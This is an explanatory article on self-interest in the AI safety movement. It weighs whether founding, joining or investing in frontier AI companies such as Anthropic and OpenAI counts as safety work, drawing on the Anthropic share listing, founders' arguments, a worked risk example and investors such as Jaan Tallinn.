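# Self-interest in the AI safety movement: whether founding AI companies or seeking wealth counts as safety work

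## The AI safety movement, its stake in AI companies, and the charge of rationalisation

The AI safety movement consists of the researchers, funders, campaigners and company staff who work to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI, such as AI systems escaping human control or people using AI to build weapons capable of mass killing. Since 2015, some members of the movement have founded, joined or invested in frontier AI companies, which train the most capable AI models of their time, and several have become very rich. They say that AI is safer with careful people at the front of the field than without them. Critics, many from the same movement, reply that the founders and investors have talked themselves into a belief that makes them money.

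### The movement and effective altruism

The AI safety movement grew in the 2000s and early 2010s around a few small research institutes and online forums. Much of its money and many of its recruits came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Effective altruists first became known for their work on global poverty, where they compared charities by how much good a given sum would do. Comparing causes in the same way led many of them to AI. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they came to rank it among humanity's most neglected risks. The two movements only partly overlap, since many effective altruists work on other causes, such as malaria or farm animals, and many AI safety researchers have never called themselves effective altruists.

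The overlap is easiest to see at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Nolan reports that most of its early employees came from the AI safety movement, and many of those from effective altruism. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, once advised Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of effective altruist causes. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded that funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025. In KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan recalls discussing what kinds of charity could do the most good with Dario Amodei on a car journey when both were doctoral students. Daniela Amodei has said that she does not identify with the term "effective altruism".

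People in AI safety were among Anthropic's closest allies for most of its existence, but some broke with it openly as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded a body that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, told Nolan that Anthropic "is absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". On the day the shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters and demanded a ban on using AI systems to build more powerful AI without human direction. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that the company had tried to create "a race to the top on safety", in which AI companies compete to be careful, and that it remained true to that aim.

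### Four terms

Equity means shares in a company, or rights to them. It gains value if the company does well and can become worthless if the company fails. Young technology companies often pay founders and staff partly in equity, and staff usually earn their shares over several years, so those who leave early forfeit some of them. Donors to AI safety hold equity too. Three of effective altruism's largest funders invested in Anthropic when it was young: Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook; Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype; and Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Researchers who own no shares can still have an indirect stake if they hope for grants from people who do.

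Someone has a conflict of interest when others trust them to judge a matter and they stand to gain or lose by the verdict. A father who judges a school baking contest has one if his daughter has entered a cake. He may mark her cake fairly, or even too harshly for fear of looking partial, but he still has a conflict because of his position. So when critics say that a company's safety researcher has a conflict of interest in advising whether to release a model, they have described her job and her shares but haven't yet shown anything about her advice.

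Motivated reasoning is reasoning that favours a conclusion the reasoner wants, usually without his noticing. For example, a man who has fallen in love with a house might pay for a second opinion if the surveyor finds damp, but sign that afternoon if the surveyor finds nothing. He has not lied to anyone, and each step looks sensible when he describes it, but he holds the unwelcome report to a higher standard than the welcome one. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich described people as asking whether they can believe a claim they like, but whether they must believe a claim they dislike.

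Rationalisation means producing a justification for a choice one made for another reason. A woman buys a new phone because she likes the look of it, then tells her husband that the old battery was about to fail. She may half believe this. She decided first and found her reason afterwards, whereas the man with the house had a wish that shaped his judgement before he decided. In practice the same person often does both, and critics of AI founders tend to use "rationalisation" for either.

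### Chronology, 2015 to 2026

- December 2015: Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit research laboratory.
- March 2019: OpenAI set up a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control, and capped the returns of its first investors at a hundred times what they put in.
- 2021: Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic.
- November 2022: FTX collapsed into bankruptcy, and with it went the fortune that Bankman-Fried had promised to effective altruist causes.
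- October 2025: OpenAI restructured. Its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit, and the nonprofit kept control and a stake of about a quarter.
- 19 November 2026: Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange in New York.

### The Anthropic listing in figures

Anthropic (2026) reports in its closing statement that the offering comprised 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion before fees. The company's share of that was $91.6 billion. Existing shareholders, whom Anthropic does not name, sold 23.6 million shares, worth just under $2 billion. Alongside the public sale, Anthropic sold another $26.0 billion of shares privately to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which brought the total to about $119.5 billion. Early news reports gave $81.3 billion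 for the public offering because the banks running the sale had not yet exercised their option on extra shares. Even that sum broke the record of $75 billion that SpaceX had set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

At the offer price Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, up from the $965 billion at which private investors had valued it in May. Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50, 34% above the offer price, which put the company on course for a valuation of $2 trillion. They reached $114.99 before falling back, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026) gives a first-day close of $97.17. The shares kept falling and closed below $83 as late as 25 November. MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked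 into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) gives a closing price of $121.04 on 3 December, after six straight days of gains.

The share price is a safer guide to how holders fared than the reported valuations, which are harder to reconcile. Nolan reports a valuation of about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day, while MarketWatch reports $1.58 trillion on 3 December, when the share price was a good deal higher. The first figure implies about 18 billion shares and the second about 13 billion, probably because only one count includes shares that the company has promised to staff and others but not yet issued.

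An employee with 10,000 shares would have had a holding worth $830,000 at the offer price and $1.1 million at the opening trade. Its value would have fallen below $830,000 six days later and reached $1.2 million on 3 December. The co-founders hold far more, though they say they will give away 80% of it, KQED reports.

### Three different charges

Critics who speak of self-interest in the movement may be accusing AI founders of insincerity or of motivated reasoning, or they may mean that the structure of a company constrains its founders almost regardless of what they believe. A good reply to one charge often doesn't answer the others. A surgeon who part-owns a clinic and recommends an operation there could face the same three charges. He may know that the operation is useless and want the fee. He may believe in it because he read the favourable studies more charitably than the unfavourable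 ones. Or his beliefs may hardly matter, because the clinic has loans to repay and the owners would replace him if he sent too many patients home.

The charge of insincerity is that the founders never believed the safety case they put to recruits, donors and governments. The best evidence on this comes from before there was money to be made, or from settings where the founders had no audience to please, and includes early papers, private emails disclosed in lawsuits, and well-paid offers they turned down. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research paper on how AI systems might cause accidents. It appeared five years before the company existed, so it is hard to argue that they invented the worry to sell Claude. But the paper is evidence only that they believed AI could be dangerous, not that they believed a new AI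 company would reduce the danger.

Accounts of Anthropic's founding are more relevant to that second belief. Several former employees told Nolan that the group left OpenAI mainly because it thought the leadership took safety too lightly and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some added that personal conflict between Altman and Dario Amodei played a part. They were speaking years later, and their accounts allow for mixed motives, which are compatible with sincerity. Later public statements are weaker evidence. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus, the legal document that accompanies a share sale, that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But American law requires companies to disclose serious risks to their business, so Anthropic might have included the warning even if its leaders did not believe it.

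Critics who accuse the founders of motivated reasoning accept that they are sincere, so proof of their sincerity doesn't answer the charge. The critics claim that the founders believe building AI is the safer course because they profit from believing it, and that without the stake they would have judged the same evidence differently. Testing this would require knowing whether people's views shift after they acquire equity, and in which direction. It would also help to know whether they said in advance what would change their minds, and whether they kept to it. It is a bad sign if a founder's errors about risk all favour letting the company carry on, and reassuring if they go in both directions.

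Comparing the views of insiders and outsiders cannot alone show whether a stake in an AI company biases judgement. If staff at AI companies think building AI is wiser than equally expert academics do, the stake may have changed their minds, or they may have joined because they already thought so, while people who disagreed stayed away. Only tracking the same people over time can separate the two explanations, and even that is imperfect, because people also learn things inside a company that outsiders cannot see. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 over safety concerns and spoke at the protest on the day of the listing. His case shows that working at an AI company does not determine everyone's judgement, but it is little evidence about the colleagues who stayed, who may have weighed the same facts honestly and reached a different conclusion.

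The structural charge is that founders will follow commercial incentives whatever they believe. A frontier AI company needs enormous sums for computing power, raises them from investors who expect a return, and must keep pace with its rivals to continue raising money. A leader who slows down for safety's sake risks losing customers, staff and eventually the job. On this view, Dario Amodei's sincerity is irrelevant. The relevant evidence is what companies did when a safety measure hurt their business, who has the power to stop a release or dismiss the chief executive, and whether companies with different owners behave differently under the same pressure. If a company had a record of putting safety ahead of its commercial interests, that would count against the charge, especially if it did so while rivals were catching up.

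Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, and three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. On 21 December it joins the Nasdaq-100, an index of the largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange, and MarketWatch notes that funds tracking the index will then have to buy its shares. Many of its owners will be savers who have never thought about AI risk. Whether this changes any of the company's decisions depends on how much say ordinary shareholders have, and a company can set its voting rules to give them little.

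The charges of insincerity and motivated reasoning cannot both be true of the same person and the same belief, since nobody can both lack a belief and hold it out of self-interest. The structural charge could be true alongside either of them or on its own, so it is the only one of the three that could still apply if the founders were honest and clear-headed.

None of the three, even if true, shows that the case for building AI companies is wrong. That depends on whether its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. An umbrella seller has a motive to forecast rain, but the forecast may still be right. Motive matters more when listeners cannot check the premises and must take the speaker's word, as they often must when the evidence is inside a company.

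## The case for building AI companies in order to make AI safer

People who build advanced AI despite fearing it have defended the choice with four arguments. They say that powerful AI will be built whether or not they build it, so careful people should build it first; that serious safety research requires the most capable models; that a successful careful company can change its rivals' practices and the law; and that only a company can raise the money needed. Each argument depends on a different premise, so a reader can accept one and reject the others.

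### Powerful AI is coming anyway

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested "a Manhattan Project for AI", in which the technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit and the researchers would earn start-up-style rewards if it worked. Musk replied that this was probably worth a conversation, and in December they launched OpenAI. The emails became public years later in Musk's lawsuit against Altman.

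Set out in steps, the argument is:

- Someone will build powerful AI at about the same time whether or not careful people join in.
- How dangerous it turns out to be depends on who builds it and how.
- The founders would take more care than whoever would otherwise be in front.
- Therefore, the founders should build it and try to lead.

Dario Amodei argues that who builds AI affects how safe it is. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the odds of disaster depend on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is going on inside it, what safeguards they put on it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, which would mean that it made no difference to safety which developer was in front.

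OpenAI's founders argued that AI needed a more careful developer than Google, and Anthropic's founders later made, in effect, the same argument about OpenAI. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, the year before OpenAI was founded, and Musk wrote in February 2016 that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news". By 2017 two of his co-founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, were warning him that his own plans for OpenAI would let him become a dictator if he chose. Amodei's group left OpenAI at the end of 2020, and in CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a public interview at the Council on Foreign Relations in early 2025, he gave safety as the reason. One can read this history as support for the argument, since it suggests that the field did need a more careful company, or as a warning, since OpenAI's founders had been just as sure that they were the careful ones.

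The argument depends most on the premise that AI would arrive at about the same time without the founders. Amodei has held a version of this premise throughout 2026. In January, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) called the arrival of powerful AI "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable", and in November he wrote that a pause was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. At the Council on Foreign Relations he said that only three to five companies, all American, had been able to make frontier models until DeepSeek, a Chinese company, caught up with their engineering. Quartz took the January essay to mean that nobody inside the race can be trusted to slow it down. If so, Anthropic presumably can't be trusted to slow it down either.

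"Inevitable" can mean that no single company could stop AI by staying out, or that all of them together couldn't stop it. Anthropic's leaders mostly argue for the first, weaker claim. Gizmodo's *Anthropic (Sorta) Calls for Pause on AI Development* reports on a June 2026 post in which the co-founder Jack Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro wrote that slowing down would probably be good if it were possible, and that they expected Anthropic to join a slowdown if its rivals verifiably did the same. They feared that the least cautious developers would catch up while the others waited. Some defenders add that unused computing power would accumulate during a delay, creating an "overhang" that allows a sudden jump later. But even if a company can't prevent powerful AI, its entry into the field might make that AI arrive sooner, perhaps by a year.

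Inevitability is also a poor reason for any particular course of action. Musk signed an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and launched a new AI company a few months later. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, published by If Anyone Builds It as an online companion to a book that argues against building superhuman AI, quotes him explaining in June 2025 that "you can either be a spectator or a participant". He added that he would like to be alive to see it even if it turned out badly. That is a reason to take part, but it bears on safety only if the participant is more careful than the people he displaces.

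### Safety research needs the most capable models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) makes a different case, which would hold even if Anthropic never took the lead. The company published it in March 2023, when it had about two years of research behind it and had only just begun to offer Claude to users. The argument is roughly this:

- The gravest dangers will show themselves only in very capable models, so researchers have to study such models.
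- Studying them properly means training them in-house.
- The safety gained is worth more than the harm done by speeding AI up.
- Therefore, safety researchers need an organisation of their own that builds frontier models.

Anthropic gave four reasons for working with large models. Some of the most serious problems may arise only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models. These include constitutional AI, in which a model learns to follow written principles, and debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. Researchers also need to see how well their methods work as models grow. Finally, if large models turn out to be very dangerous, the world will need convincing evidence, which Anthropic expected could come only from experiments on large models.

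A footnote addresses the objection that safety researchers could pay to use other companies' models. A paying customer can send a model questions and read its answers, but interpretability research, which tries to work out how a model arrives at its answers, needs access to the model's internals. So do many experiments that retrain a model to see how its behaviour changes. In 2023 outsiders could do little of either on a frontier model.

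The value of the research depends on how hard the problem is, and Anthropic said it didn't know. In its optimistic scenario, existing methods are largely sufficient, and the company's safety work makes little difference to the risk of catastrophe. In its intermediate scenario, catastrophe is a real possibility but a large scientific effort could prevent it, so the company's job is to find safe ways of training models and spread them. In its pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system much more capable than people are, and the company's job is to prove this and "sound the alarm". The argument is strongest in the intermediate scenario. In the pessimistic one, building frontier models helps only if the evidence arrives early enough and persuades everyone else to stop, and Anthropic conceded that the signs might be "sudden and hard to spot".

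Anthropic also conceded that safety research could speed up the technology it was meant to make safe, and described some precautions. The company generally did not publish research on making models more capable. It trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research before offering it to the public. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that this delayed the release by about six months, just before OpenAI's ChatGPT took off, and that the company waited partly because it did not want to start a race.

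The argument depends on the claim that researchers cannot do the important work from outside AI companies, or on weaker models. Anthropic's own plans show that they can do some of it on small models. The 2023 document proposes training deceptive tendencies into small models, because they are too weak to do damage, and says the company had already found a mechanism in small language models that helps explain how they learn from the text they are given. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that pausing in 2023 to study the models of the day would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, whereas current models are a "gold mine". This fits the claim that researchers learn more from capable models, but it also suggests that being at the frontier in 2023 taught Anthropic less about the worst dangers than its founding argument might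 lead one to expect.

In the September essay, Amodei also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuous access similar to what its employees have. If this works and other companies copy it, safety researchers could study frontier models closely without owning the company that trains them. They would still need that company's permission, which is perhaps the best remaining reason to want their own company.

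### Race to the top

Research done inside one company protects people from its rivals' models only if the rivals use it. The researcher Andy Matuschak complained in *Anthropic*, his notes on the 2023 document, that the document never explains why other laboratories would pay attention to published safety work. Amodei's answer, which he calls the race to the top, is now the centre of Anthropic's case.

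- Companies copy a rival's safety practice when lacking it costs them staff, customers or reputation.
- A company that is both careful and successful can create that pressure, and lawmakers will listen to it.
- The pressure towards safety outweighs the extra pressure towards speed.
- Therefore, such a company makes the whole industry safer, including the models it doesn't build.

Amodei's favourite example is recruitment. Many of Anthropic's recruits come because of some responsible practice. He writes in the November essay that when one accepts a job, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. After a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. The mechanism is plausible because AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of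 researchers. But he doesn't name the practices or the companies, and firms that lose a candidate have many other reasons to change course.

Anthropic's responsible scaling policy is a case that outsiders can check. Anthropic published the policy in September 2023 to tie the development and release of its models to safety measures. It borrowed the idea from the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. A model reaches the third level if, for example, it could help an unskilled person do work towards a biological weapon that would otherwise take someone with a doctorate in virology. Anthropic must then protect the model more closely against theft and ensure it refuses such requests. Fortune (2025) reports that Amodei wanted the policy to set an example, and he told the Council on Foreign Relations that the other companies all followed within a few months.

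That is a little generous. OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023, but Google DeepMind's came in May 2024, the same month that 16 companies promised governments at a summit in Seoul that they would publish such policies. Anthropic published first and its rivals' documents resemble its own, so some influence seems likely. But governments were also pushing for these policies, and it is hard to say how many companies would have published them without that pressure. Copying a policy is also easier than keeping the commitments in it, and Anthropic has since dropped its own commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally.

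Anthropic's attempts to make AI safer through legislation also have a mixed record. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints Amodei's long reply to nine complaints about the company's conduct from the AI policy campaigner Nathan Calvin. Amodei says that Anthropic played a key part in passing SB 53, a 2025 California law that makes the largest AI developers publish their safety plans, at a time when supporting regulation was politically risky. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for stronger regulation of AI* (Leath, 2026) reports that in June 2026 he proposed letting the government block the release of unsafe systems "in a narrow way". His November essay goes further and asks for compulsory audits and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Between June and November, however, someone leaked a bill that Anthropic had drafted for Congress. It would have overridden so much state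 law that Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter and often praises the company, thought it was not clearly better than no bill. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better. Lawmakers evidently listen to a company of this size, but its influence helps safety only when it asks for laws that improve safety.

Anthropic and its leaders have given different accounts of how far ahead the company has to be. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it had started to release Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed, which suggests that it was content to follow. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, relays a critic's charge that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that they would release only "second-best" models. Amodei now says that the race to the top is "hugely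 more effective" for a company at the frontier. One of Calvin's complaints was about a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei granted that this, too, could have gone better, and he wrote in a footnote to his November essay that the race to the top still works from behind, but less powerfully.

The footnote matters because, as the same essay acknowledges, "being ahead also accelerates the field". The argument therefore depends on whether a leading company does more to make its rivals careful than to make them hurry. A rival that loses engineers and customers to Anthropic may adopt its safety tests or spend another $10 billion on a better coding model, and it could easily do both. Amodei believes Anthropic's record shows that the effect on safety is larger. He has given examples of that effect, including costly choices meant to prove that the company's care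 is real. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports his statement that Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months. He has not estimated how much the company speeds up its rivals.

### Only a company can raise the money

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and soon ran short of money. In November 2015 Musk told Brockman that $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He wanted to announce $1 billion, and promised to cover whatever others did not give. On the day of the launch Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counter-offers to the new staff, so he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. OpenAI later said it had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors (Fortune, 2024). In December 2018 Musk wrote that the project needed "billions per year immediately or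 forget it". Three months later OpenAI set up its for-profit arm. OpenAI has since said that a nonprofit seemed right at first but that the structure had to change "to attract the capital necessary for the mission".

The argument that OpenAI's founders drew from this, and that Anthropic's founders acted on from the start, goes:

- Frontier research costs more than donors will give or governments have offered.
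- Investors will pay for it if they expect a return.
- A company can take their money and still put safety first when the two conflict.
- Therefore, people who want to do safety work at the frontier have to build a business.

Costs grew as they expected, and no charity could pay them. Amodei recalled that when he and his colleagues first measured how models improve with size, training a model cost between $1,000 and $10,000, about the size of an academic grant. By early 2025 companies were approaching $10 billion, at least a million times as much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's listing documents, reports that Anthropic raised $141 billion before going public and committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power.

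A government might have paid for the earlier frontier models. Anthropic itself pointed out in 2023 that training one still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope or the Large Hadron Collider, both of which governments funded without shareholders. So for several years governments could have afforded a public laboratory for frontier AI, but none chose to build one. The cost of staying at the frontier also depends on what competitors spend, so every well-funded company that joins helps raise it for the rest.

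Even so, the argument is sound about the cost of competing today, but weaker on whether investors' money leaves the founders free to act on their fears. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. Gizmodo was therefore not quite right when it wrote in June that a listed Anthropic would have a legal duty to do what was best for its shareholders. A trust whose members are meant to have no financial stake can choose most of the board. The seven co-founders jointly control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, so ordinary shareholders have little power to overrule them.

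These rules let the directors give up profit for safety but don't require it, and they do nothing about competitors. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, the core of Anthropic's business plan is AI that improves AI, and the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve this. A month earlier, Amodei had written that companies should pursue such AI "very carefully, if at all".

### A worked example of entering the race

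Amodei claims that a company run as he describes could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be without that company. Invented numbers can illustrate what this claim requires. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a careless company leads the field and 12% if a careful one does. (Both figures fall within Amodei's own estimate of 10 to 25% for a civilisation-scale disaster.) Suppose also that only careless companies are competing now, and that a careful one would have a 25% chance of ending up in the lead if it entered.

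If it stays out, the risk is 20%. If it enters, there is a 25% chance of facing the 12% risk and a 75% chance of facing the 20% risk, for an average of 18%. Entering therefore appears to lower the risk by 2 percentage points. But another competitor may also make everyone hurry, which would raise the risk whoever wins. Entering is safer overall only if this adds less than 2 percentage points to the average risk.

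| Risk added by the extra competition | Total risk if the careful company enters | Compared with staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 19% | 1 point safer |
| 2 points | 20% | no difference |
| 3 points | 21% | 1 point more dangerous |

More generally, starting a company lowers overall risk when the chance of taking the lead, multiplied by the difference in risk between a careless and a careful leader, is greater than the risk added by the new competition. In the example, that product is 0.25 × 8, or 2 points. A founder who puts the chance of leading at 50% instead of 25% would estimate a gain of 4 points, and could accept twice as much added risk from competition.

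The race to the top can also change the answer. Suppose the careful company's example lowers the risk under a careless leader from 20% to 18%. Before counting competition, the average risk after entry is then 16.5%. That is a gain of 3.5 points, so entry helps even if competition adds 3 points of risk. Much of Anthropic's case rests on its influence over other companies because, on these figures, it has a three-in-four chance of not leading, and in that case only its influence can do any good.

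Nobody can measure how much risk the extra competition adds, because that would require running the same years again without the company. Researchers can look for clues, such as whether rivals brought releases forward after a new entrant's launch, but converting a few months' acceleration into a percentage chance of catastrophe is guesswork. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the added risk is 1 percentage point or 3, and that difference determines whether founding the company did good or harm. This uncertainty lets people's motives influence their estimates. Someone who would love to run an AI company can settle on 1 point without lying, as can a critic who already dislikes AI companies and settles on 3.

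The table also compares entering only with doing nothing, though the founders had other options. Suppose they could instead campaign for an international limit on AI, with a 10% chance of success, and that the limit would cut the risk from 20% to 4%. The campaign would cut the risk by 1.6 points on average, which beats founding the company if competition adds 1 point and the company's example changes nothing. These figures are as arbitrary as the others, but showing that entry beats doing nothing isn't enough to show that it was the best use of the founders' talents. If Anyone Builds It objects to the whole comparison. It points out that engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance that a bridge will fail seriously in 50 years, and that nobody would open one with a 12% risk because a worse builder had planned one with 20%. Anthropic's defenders would reply that the company has no power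 to keep the bridge closed.

### What the case does not claim

The founders can make this case while admitting that they profit. Altman's first email offered the researchers a financial reward. In June 2015 he proposed to pay part of it in Y Combinator shares, so that their gains would be "uncorrelated to what they build", which he said should remove some of the conflict of interest. In November, before OpenAI had a name, Musk objected that shares in one organisation and a salary from another would muddle people's incentives.

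Anthropic's version of the argument depends partly on profit. The September essay describes the aim as showing that a company can "build carefully and succeed commercially", and if a careful company went bankrupt, its rivals would draw the opposite conclusion. So the founders' wealth doesn't contradict their case, but it can't support it either, because a founder who cared only about money would also have wanted commercial success.

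Holders of this view do not claim to be free of bias. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development", though it was referring to its forecast of rapid progress, not to whether the company should exist. Matuschak also complained that the document never discusses the incentives of founders, funders and staff, all of whom would gain from going faster.

Amodei also denies that the race to the top means rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. He has partly moved away from the view in Altman's email, where the aim was to get there first. He now wants the whole industry to slow down, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

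His essays also give a reason for building AI that is unrelated to safety. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Someone who agrees might accept a somewhat higher risk of catastrophe for those cures, and found an AI company in good conscience. But believing the cures are worth the risk doesn't make founding the company safety work.

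## The case for earning or investing a fortune to pay for safety

Someone who thinks a careful AI company does no good can still argue that AI's profits should pay for safety research. Researchers and campaigners need salaries, and much of their work has no paying customer. On this view, the important questions are who ends up with the money and how they spend it. People first made the argument about donating from a salary, mostly in jobs unrelated to AI, and investors later applied it to shares in AI companies.

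### Earning to give

Earning to give means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the pay. The essayist Brian Tomasik recommended it to activists in 2006, and the philosopher William MacAskill made it well known after co-founding 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, in 2011. Suppose a graduate can earn $40,000 a year at a charity or $200,000 at a bank. If she joins the bank and gives half her pay to the charity, it can fund two and a half salaries instead of just hers.

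MacAskill added that if someone turns down a charity job to work at a bank, a person nearly as good will probably take the charity job, so the charity loses little. Whoever would otherwise have taken the bank job would probably keep the money rather than donate it. In a 2014 paper MacAskill extended this argument to morally controversial careers, on the grounds that the bank would do much the same harm with someone else in the job. Donors can also switch causes easily. A banker who decides that AI is a worse threat than malaria can redirect her donations within a week, whereas a malaria researcher would have to retrain.

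The argument fails if a cause lacks skilled people more than money. 80,000 Hours came to think this was true of many causes, and by 2015 it was advising that only a small minority of its readers should earn to give in the long run. It also came to advise against jobs that do serious direct harm, even when the donations seem to outweigh the harm.

The point about replacement is weaker for AI than for banking. A bank that loses one trader can hire another who will make similar trades, but exceptional AI researchers are scarce. One who joins a frontier company to fund safety work might speed up the company's AI development more than her replacement would have. MacAskill's argument is stronger for an accountant at the same company, who is easier to replace. Anthropic's founders and many of its staff have pledged to give away much of their equity, but most of them also defend the work itself,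 so they don't rely on this argument alone.

### Jaan Tallinn's policy

Investors can make far more than employees without doing any of the work. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype engineer who became one of Anthropic's first backers, has thought publicly about this for longer than most. He grew worried about AI in 2009 after a four-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on its dangers. He then co-founded two organisations that study threats to human survival, and invested in DeepMind. He was already rich before Anthropic existed, as Fortune (2020) cites an estimate that he was worth $900 million in 2019.

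At first he hoped to steer the companies. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, based on a 2023 interview, reports that he had put more than $100 million into over 100 start-ups. "I want to displace money that doesn't care," he said. But he had already concluded that "Plan A failed". Anthropic and the other AI companies he had funded had declined to sign the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, and he complained that people who worried about AI in private were avoiding public action on it. He still thought Anthropic was by far the most safety-conscious of them, but he wasn't sure that anyone should be doing what it did.

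In a later online discussion of Anthropic's history, he described his policy as roughly "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". This justification can hold even if the first fails, because it doesn't depend on the companies listening to their investors. He gave three reasons for the policy. Well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, so his refusal would not stop them. He gives more when he is richer. And the world needs his donations more if AI advances quickly, which is also when AI shares should do well.

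Tallinn accepted that there was a fair objection to this. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who proposed a precursor to Bitcoin, had revealed that he turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. Tallinn thought investors in his position should ask what policy people like them ought to follow, rather than weigh each purchase separately. A single investor who stays out changes little, but if every worried investor did so, a new AI company might find it harder to attract money and talent. Wei Dai said his own reasons were different. He had not wanted to signal approval of Anthropic's plans or take part in something he thought increased the danger, and he feared that owning the shares would bias what he thought and said about the company.

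Another critic pressed Tallinn on whether the safety work he paid for had made up for the extra competition. The critic argued that investing in a company looks like endorsing it and makes it harder to criticise the company later, and suggested that Tallinn publish any worries about a company before investing, so that engineers thinking of joining could read them.

Tallinn agreed that investing signals approval, and said this had given him pause at the time, when he discussed it with Yudkowsky and a colleague. He thought the names of safety-minded investors might have helped Anthropic recruit, though he wasn't sure. He also admitted that he could not tell whether the overall effect was good or bad, a problem he said comes up repeatedly when his fund decides on grants. But he denied that Anthropic would have struggled to raise the money elsewhere, and he did not think the world would obviously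 be better if he had refused to invest. On publishing his worries, he said only that he almost never has such worries about companies outside AI.

His policy may also produce money too slowly to help. Owners of shares in a private company often cannot sell them, so a fortune on paper may not pay for any research. Grants through his Survival and Flourishing Fund rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024, and he said those figures left out about half his giving. But he accepted that his policy "does not work too well" if dangerous AI arrives very soon, and he thinks it may. *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026) reports that he told the BBC in December that he expected "extinction in the next few years" unless humans keep AI under control, and that the training of new models should stop. Anthropic's listing has made his shares easier to sell, but if his forecast is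 right, he has very little time to sell them, find people to fund and get useful results.

### The early investors in Anthropic

Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, which raised $124 million. Semafor reports that he contacted Dario Amodei as soon as he heard that Amodei was leaving OpenAI, while Forbes Kazakhstan (2026) says that Amodei approached him. Tallinn was glad to see a company focused on safety, but he also called it "proliferation", because another competitor might speed everyone up. He turned down a board seat and argued for giving it to Luke Muehlhauser, an AI safety researcher he trusted to share his worries. By November 2026, Forbes Kazakhstan was crediting Anthropic with making him a billionaire.

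Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder, joined the same round with his wife, Cari Tuna. He had earlier donated to OpenAI and fallen out with its leaders as it became more commercial. At Anthropic he was a board observer, which let him attend meetings but not vote. In a New York Times article from the day of the listing, Moskovitz says the couple invested "to promote safety, not racing" and that every frontier company should slow down. Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, reproduces much of the article.

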